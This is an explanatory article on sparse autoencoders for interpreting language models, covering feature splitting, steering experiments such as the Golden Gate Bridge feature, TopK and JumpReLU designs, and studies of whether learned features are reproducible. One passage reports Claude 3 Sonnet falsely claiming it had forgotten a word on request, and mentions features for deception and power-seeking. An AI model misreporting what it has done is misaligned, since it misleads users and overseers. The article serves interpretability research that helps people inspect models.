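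A polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when researchers inspect only its strongest activations, so Jermyn scored samples from across each unit's range of activation, 412 in all. The median score for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning he usually could not even guess what a neuron represented.

The gap is very large, but the evidence comes from one person who worked on the project. Features also fire much less often than neurons, so he may sometimes have been able to guess whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. Research from 2026 with newer methods has produced results more favorable to neurons.

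The team then used Anthropic's language model Claude to rate many more features and neurons. For each one, Claude read text examples with the activations marked and wrote a short explanation. In a new conversation, Claude used only that explanation to predict the activations on 60 unseen snippets. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and features scored significantly higher than neurons.

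Claude also used the explanations to distinguish tokens that a feature or neuron makes more likely from random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is useful because the SAE was not trained on the model's output.

The scores for predicted activations depend heavily on the choice of snippets. The unit fired in about half of them, but a typical feature fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When the team reweighted the results to reflect ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Reweighting puts nearly all the weight for a rare feature on text where it doesn't fire, so even a few false positives sharply lower its score. The reweighted test may therefore be too strict, but the original test gives little information about how often an explanation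 would produce false positives in practice.

### Features of the model or features of the text

An SAE could learn interpretable features from a model that has learned nothing, because the text itself has structure. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries in each of the transformer's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Most of the others fired on arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as LaTeX documents and computer code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations of these.

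The median automated score for predicting activations was nevertheless higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. A feature that fires on every instance of one word is very easy to explain. After the team excluded single-word features, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about the same as ordinary neurons. Jermyn's ratings also favoured the trained model. A high automated score alone therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Effects on the output are better evidence, and Claude's guesses about those effects were no better than chance for the shuffled model.

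### How much of the layer the features replace

The team also measured how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real neuron activations. If the loss were 3.00 normally, 4.00 with the MLP block's activations set to zero, and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the SAE would recover 0.79 of the 1.00 reduction in loss that the block provides, or 79%. The main dictionary did in fact recover 79%, and a dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

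These percentages probably overstate how well the features capture the MLP block, and recovering 79% of the loss doesn't mean that researchers understand 79% of what the block does. Setting the activations to zero does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In informal experiments, the team got similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a much smaller MLP block. The remaining loss may also be the hardest to explain, because it could come from a very large number of rare features.

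### One feature becomes three

When the team trained larger dictionaries on the same model, broad features often split into narrower ones. They called this feature splitting. The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which fires throughout base64 strings. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

Two of the three base64 features were easy to understand. One fires mostly on letters and the other on single digits. The digit feature gives less support to another digit as the next token because of how the text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to fire on strings that decode to readable text,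 a distinction nobody had been looking for.

Splitting also produced many features for common words, including more than a hundred in one of the larger dictionaries that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Some features merge as others split, so they don't form a strict hierarchy.

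Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has tight clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with one or two broad features. If they are right, a larger dictionary splits the same clusters into more specific features, and the exact size matters less than one might think.

But the L1 penalty could produce some of the splitting by itself. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions, both active at strength 1. Two separate features would have activations that add up to 2. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing halfway between them, can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. This lowers the penalty by about 30%, so training favors the combined feature even if the model doesn't use one.

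The team acknowledged that the penalty may favor combined features too strongly, but expected at least some of them to be real. If the model had separate features for "the" and "physics", it could only add their effects, making both the words that usually follow "the" and the words common in physics more likely. A combined feature lets it predict more accurately what follows "the" in a physics text. The experiments can't show how many of the hundred features for "the" exist for this reason.

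There may also be no correct number of features. The team suggested that some concepts might occupy a continuous surface instead of a single direction, in which case an SAE could keep dividing the surface into smaller pieces. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic researchers reported interpretable features in an eight-layer transformer, but still no clear evidence that they had found the "true features" or all of them.

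### How many features reappear in a second model

The Arabic feature matched its counterpart in the second transformer more closely than average. For each feature in the main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in the second model's dictionary with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. This comparison somewhat favors features, since each had thousands of possible matches and each neuron had only 512, but it suggests that SAEs find something the two models share.

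Features that fire on the same text can differ in their measured effects on the logits. The two Arabic features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on individual tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both strongly raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but they also had small, apparently random effects on thousands of others. In an extreme case, two features had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predict the full stop that follows, which was the only token whose logit either feature raised by much. When the team counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, features that fired together usually had similar effects too.

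The two transformers had the same design and training data, which makes this an easy test of whether features are universal. Some features also resembled what earlier work had found in other models, including neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals. The team took these results as evidence that features "have some existence beyond individual models", but took no position on whether models are really made of them. In later, stricter work, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE can behave well without learning reproducible features.

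### Features that trigger one another through the text

Some features work in sequence as the model generates text. One feature makes a certain kind of token more likely, and if the model produces one, it activates another feature at the next step. The team compared these groups of features to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules.

The simplest case has one feature. The base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely, and those tokens activate it again. Two features are enough to write variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one active on the capitals and the other on the underscores. A group of four can produce basic HTML, the code used for web pages:

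1. A feature active on an opening bracket predicts the name of a tag, such as "div".
2. A feature active on tag names predicts the closing bracket.
3. A feature active on closing brackets predicts spaces or a new line.
4. A feature active on those spaces predicts another opening bracket.

The features in these groups are connected only through the text the model has written, so the groups are not circuits in the usual sense. The model learned to predict each token separately, and the features fit together because real web pages follow this pattern. The examples are also simplified. They come from the 512-feature dictionary, and the HTML group doesn't cover what happens when a tag contains a link. In larger dictionaries, each of the four features would split and the diagram would be far more complicated. They also contain chains of very specific features that together reproduce memorised phrases,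 such as part of a standard legal disclaimer in software licences.

### Parallel work on larger models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of that group describes the two projects as a form of replication because neither team knew the other was doing such similar work. Both projects followed an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had already used SAEs to look for features in superposition.

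Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons. Their SAE used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, which halves the memory it needs. Bricken and colleagues kept the two separate because they found that the encoder's weights could then differ from the decoder's in ways that helped tell similar features apart. Training in Cunningham and colleagues' Pythia study also took much less compute, using 5 to 50 million activations and less than an hour per run on one GPU.

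Cunningham and colleagues scored the features by having GPT-4 write explanations and GPT-3.5 use them to predict activations. They compared the SAE's features with individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the data varies most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. The SAE's features had the highest average scores in the early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, they scored about the same as ICA's directions, and in the final layer they scored only minimally higher than the alternatives.

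Even in an early layer, the scores varied a lot. The paper lists the first five features in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The two highest-scoring features respond to words beginning with "w" and to the number 5. The feature with the negative score had the vague explanation "actions performed by a subject or object".

The group's other main result connects SAEs to circuit discovery. They gave Pythia-410M sentences from the IOI task and tried to make it respond as if one of the names were different, by patching in feature activations from the altered sentence at one layer. For each patched feature, they added to the residual stream

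(activation on the altered sentence − activation on the original) × feature direction.

ACDC determined which features to patch first. Bringing the output within a given KL divergence of the target took fewer patches with the SAE's features than with PCA directions. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to concentrate the relevant information in a few features. However, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so even patching all their features left the output further from the target.

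Reconstruction error was a serious problem. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly as if it were choosing between 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers, where many features died. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. They planned to restart dead features in future work, as the Anthropic team had done.

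Both studies used models that were tiny by 2023 standards, and a larger model needs a much larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many features as neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. Rare features might also appear only after the SAE had processed a large part of the model's training text, and the team thought that training the SAE could take more compute than training the original model.

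## Training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and open models

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained SAEs on a large language model then in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied only the residual stream halfway through the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP block's hidden layer, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train. Because the stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, a single SAE can also find a concept that the model builds across layers.

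### Up to 34 million features

The team trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a feature as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction they produced accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

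Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Other features were more abstract than any in the one-layer model. One fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the team gave the model correct code and set this feature to three times its highest recorded activation, the model produced an error message. When they gave it code with the misspelling and set the feature to minus five times that maximum, it produced the answer that the corrected code would have given.

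Another feature fired on the names of functions that add numbers, including one that added only by calling another function. When the team forced this feature on, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

Most of these features were not copies of single neurons. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Templeton and colleagues repeated the automated test from the one-layer study, and a hundred random features scored significantly higher on average than a hundred random neurons.

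### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature from the study responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was also the most active feature each time the team gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in six languages, including Greek, Korean and Vietnamese.

To test its effect on the output, Templeton and colleagues used steering, which means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Their method has three steps:

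1. Split the residual stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error.
2. In the reconstruction, replace the feature's activation *a* with a chosen value *c*.
3. Add the error back unchanged and let the later layers run on the result.

This adds (*c* − *a*) times the feature's direction to the residual stream. The team did this at every token, with *c* set to ten times the feature's highest recorded activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

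Steering usually required values the feature never reaches by itself. The team suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the feature's maximum activation, the model tended to repeat a single token.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public version of the steered model the same week. In a post with the same title, Simon Willison describes asking the model to name a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color". The demonstration closed after 24 hours, according to *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which describes an attempt to reproduce it with an open model.

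The feature's name fits its strong activations much better than its typical ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own automated method rated text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature also activates more weakly on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and argued, as with the Arabic feature, that strong activations matter most. The steering experiment tests the direction at a strength far outside the model's normal range, so it shows how the direction can change the model's behavior but can't settle how the model ordinarily uses it, including what the weak activations do.

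The team also used features to correct a false statement. When asked to forget a word, the model normally replied that it had, although it cannot forget words on request. Among the features active just before the reply, the researchers found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and said that it could not forget it. They also found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned that a model can represent lying without lying.

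### How many features a large model might need

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features in it for only about 60% of them. Larger dictionaries filled some gaps and split existing features into more specific ones. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

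Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked this with the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly 1 divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is about once in 12 million tokens. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features.

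A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Even so, the team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training the model.

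### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model.

The GPT-4 SAE used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest feature values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting an L1 penalty to reach the number they want. The training loss is then just the squared reconstruction error.

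Suppose the encoder produces five numbers for a token, one per feature. The table compares TopK with ordinary ReLU and with JumpReLU, a rule that sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training normally sets a separate threshold for each feature, but here every threshold is 1.

| Rule | Token A: (0.9, 0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 1.2) | Token B: (0.2, 0.3, 1.8, −0.1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.9, 0.1, 2.3, 0, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 1.8, 0, 0.4) |
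| TopK, *k* = 2 | (0, 0, 2.3, 0, 1.2) | (0, 0, 1.8, 0, 0.4) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | (0, 0, 2.3, 0, 1.2) | (0, 0, 1.8, 0, 0) |

TopK removes the weak activations that ReLU lets through, but it must keep two features even on token B, where only one is strong. Gao and colleagues considered this fixed number a weakness.

OpenAI's researchers also reduced the number of dead features in their GPT-4 autoencoder. They started the encoder with the same weights as the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million features were dead, compared with as many as 90% in tests without these measures.

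Gao and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the one-layer study's measure, but even a poor reconstruction scores well on that measure. The team therefore also compared GPT-4 running on the reconstruction with ordinary models. It performed only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the missing 1.8% included much of the improvement GPT-4 had gained from the other 90%.

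Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error in a predictable way. At a fixed number of active features, the error fell along a power law towards a floor. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, the floor is

e^(−1.32) × *k*^(−0.085),

as a share of the variance. With 32 active features, this comes to about 20%, and with 128 to about 18%. Above the floor, making the dictionary ten times larger removes about 31% of the remaining error when *k* is 32. The team suggested that the floor might come from noise in the activations or from structure that an SAE of this kind can't represent.

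Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing. They also tested whether dictionaries contained features for 61 known distinctions, such as the language of a text, and whether removing a feature affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests. But many of the activations the researchers sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single meaning.

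### Repairing shrunken activations

The L1 penalty makes feature activations too small, as in the earlier example where a concept of strength 1 got a reading of 0.9. Gao and colleagues measured this by keeping the set of active features fixed and recalculating the activations to give the best reconstruction. The recalculated activations were higher on average than the original ones in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs.

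Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed in 2024, address the same fault. A gated SAE makes two separate calculations, one to decide which features are active and the other to set their strengths, so pressure to switch features off doesn't lower the strength of those that stay on. JumpReLU leaves every value above the threshold unchanged. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give its standard loss as

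‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active features).

For a single concept of strength 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2 if the feature is on and 1 if it is off. The loss is now lowest when f is exactly 1. But a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features the same, so the gradient is zero and training has to use an approximate gradient.

None of these methods is clearly best. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK performed best overall, though gated SAEs did about as well on some measures. McDougall and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan, consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives.

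### Keeping broad concepts whole

Larger dictionaries can lose broad concepts even when they reconstruct activations well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Feature splitting can leave separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't fire on some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for numbers may stop firing on percentages once the dictionary has a feature for percentages. If the percentage feature's direction already includes "number", the SAE can activate one feature instead of two, which helps it stay sparse.

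Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, take their name from Russian nesting dolls. They order the features and train several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 2,000 features, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors:

loss = Σ_m ‖**x** − **x̂**_m‖²,

where **x̂**_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild percentages too, and may have no room for a percentage feature. The number feature must therefore keep firing on them, and more specific features can appear further down the list.

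In benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Matryoshka SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. But they still contained redundant features, and different training runs did not reliably find the same useful ones. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to isolate a stable set by repeatedly training an SAE, selecting the features with the most influence on the model's loss, and restarting with only those features' encoder directions. They ran seven rounds using an SAE with about 65,000 features, and 197 features were selected in both of the last two rounds.

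### Open dictionaries and whole turns of conversation

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were closed models, so outside researchers could not repeat these experiments on them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), by Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provided SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features. Google DeepMind reports that it trained more than a trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data.

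The new SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind credits with fixing some flaws in the first release. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the SAEs on conversations, for use with the chat models. Templeton and colleagues had trained their SAEs without any conversations, and listed that as a limitation. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP block computes, including some that span several layers. McDougall and colleagues were more interested in using these tools to study circuits and strange model behaviour than in inventing new kinds of SAE.

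Long conversations produce too many feature activations for anyone to read. An SAE with 50 active features per token produces 10,000 activations on a 200-token reply, and many of them concern grammar or individual words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary alternative from June 2026, the turn-averaged SAE. It trains on the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in one conversation turn, so the same reply would produce 50 active features in total.

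In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and wrongly answered 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the turn-averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using turn-averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones, because averaging loses the specific words that make a turn easy to recognise.

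### What the reconstruction leaves out

None of these designs removes reconstruction error, and McDougall and colleagues still list measuring how much it matters as an open problem. At least part of the error has structure, so researchers can't safely ignore it as they could if it were only noise. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest, and concepts like these can end up in a small dictionary's error. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of the error, so it can't all be unrelated noise.

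The usual score can also make the error look much smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this problem to a few coordinates of the residual stream that take enormous values on certain tokens. Because of these massive activations, the first principal component alone accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

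Suppose the dominant direction carries 99% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. The total error is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%, so the SAE explains 99.7% of the total variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B were a more extreme case, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The effect was much milder in the released Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where the error outside that direction was about 2.1 times the overall error.

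Massive activations also distort rankings of which features matter. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and an SAE represents it with two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at an activation of 0.625. Their sum is exactly (1, 0) because the second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves (0.5, −0.375), with a large error in the second coordinate. The feature looks important mainly because removing it leaves the other feature's second coordinate uncancelled. Another training run could learn a different pair that reconstructs the direction equally well.

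Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real models. They ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss, then looked for features with similar directions in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

TopK contributes to the problem because it does not penalise activation size. In the example, a single feature pointing along (1, 0) needs a total activation of 1, while the pair needs 1.25, so an L1 penalty favours the single feature. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that had a match in another run.

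| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 61% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

TopK and JumpReLU replaced the L1 penalty because it shrank activations, but the penalty had also been preventing a different problem. Adding a small penalty back to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share of matched top features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

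Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this correction, 73% to 99.5% of the top features in the affected models had a match in another run. The error outside the dominant direction also fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. The correction mainly changed which features ranked as important. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features had a match, even with the dominant direction removed.

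## Are the features in the model or made by the autoencoder?

When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starting points, only about half of one SAE's features had a match in another. The unmatched features could still reflect something the model represents, or they could be by-products of a single training run. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check against, so researchers run SAEs on artificial data with known features, replace parts of the SAE or the model with random numbers, and change one training setting at a time to see which features still appear.

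### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 features, and the number active at once was set to the correct value, which researchers don't know for a real model.

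When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its features. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

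The team then made some directions much more common than others, as happens with concepts in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. But 67% is low compared with the 85% or so that the same team's SAEs explained in real models. The artificial data was also more crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions in the team's main language model experiments.

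### Autoencoders with random parts

Those experiments used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal training with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and the second let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point. The third kept the encoder's weights fixed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features fire.

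The table gives results for BatchTopK. "Probing" is the accuracy of the single most relevant feature at classifying texts by properties such as topic or sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
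|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, but the probing score of 0.69 and the editing score of 0.73 they cite come from different baselines. No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every metric. Across the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps are still small for SAEs with random parts. The paper presents this as a criticism of the usual metrics, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

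The nearly fixed decoder is also not entirely random, because training can turn each direction by up to 37° from its starting point, which keeps their cosine similarity at 0.8 or higher. At that limit, a direction is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but fixing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.55, so even small learned movements seem to matter for editing.

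Interpretability scores hardly changed. When a language model predicted each feature's activity from a written explanation, its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a nearly fixed decoder. The score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder could still learn, so nearly fixing the decoder need not lower the score much. Fixing the encoder is a stricter test, and about 30% of that SAE's features still scored above 0.7.

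### Language models that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended Bricken and colleagues' test on a scrambled transformer to larger models. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights were random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fitted the explanation.

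In the largest model, features from the randomised copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. In the smallest models, features from the trained versions had a clearer lead. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests that many of the features come from the text. A random network still gives a word similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in the randomised models usually fired on one or a few different tokens at every depth, while features in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Training therefore added something that the standard scores did not detect.

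### Repeating the same training run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one and maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

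By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying the right texts. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds, although features shared by more SAEs had better explanations on average.

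ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, as they did in Delisle and Tan's experiments. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with SAEs of the same design trained on 500 million tokens, using the same standard for shared features.

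| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the small-sample SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token ones, even though most of their features had no close match. The matches may also overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the SAEs started from the same random weights.

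More data can make dictionaries converge only if one dictionary is best. The same paper describes a result by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that suggests the best dictionary is partly ambiguous. They found that features that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that reappear across runs. On a flat map, for example, one SAE might use north and east as its directions, while another uses northeast and southeast. No direction in one pair matches a direction in the other, but either pair can describe any location on the map.

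### Larger dictionaries and compound features

A larger dictionary might resolve the ambiguity by giving every concept its own feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly on GPT-2 Small, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and none of its features breaks down into simpler ones.

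SAE stitching tests for completeness by inserting a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction error falls if the smaller SAE was missing the feature's information, and rises if it already represented that information, because the combined SAE then counts it twice. Features whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 features that were new in this sense compared with the 768-feature SAE, including one that fired on "make sure".

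Leask and colleagues tested whether features break down into simpler ones by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, instead of on the model's activations. This meta-SAE rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from an average of about four directions in a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

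The components resembled features in ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues concluded that large dictionaries combine concepts that small ones keep separate. They blamed the sparsity penalty, which favours one combined feature over two separate ones, as in the earlier example of "the" and "physics".

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The Einstein feature could contain something specific to Einstein as well as "scientist" and "German", in which case it would not be just a combination of other features.

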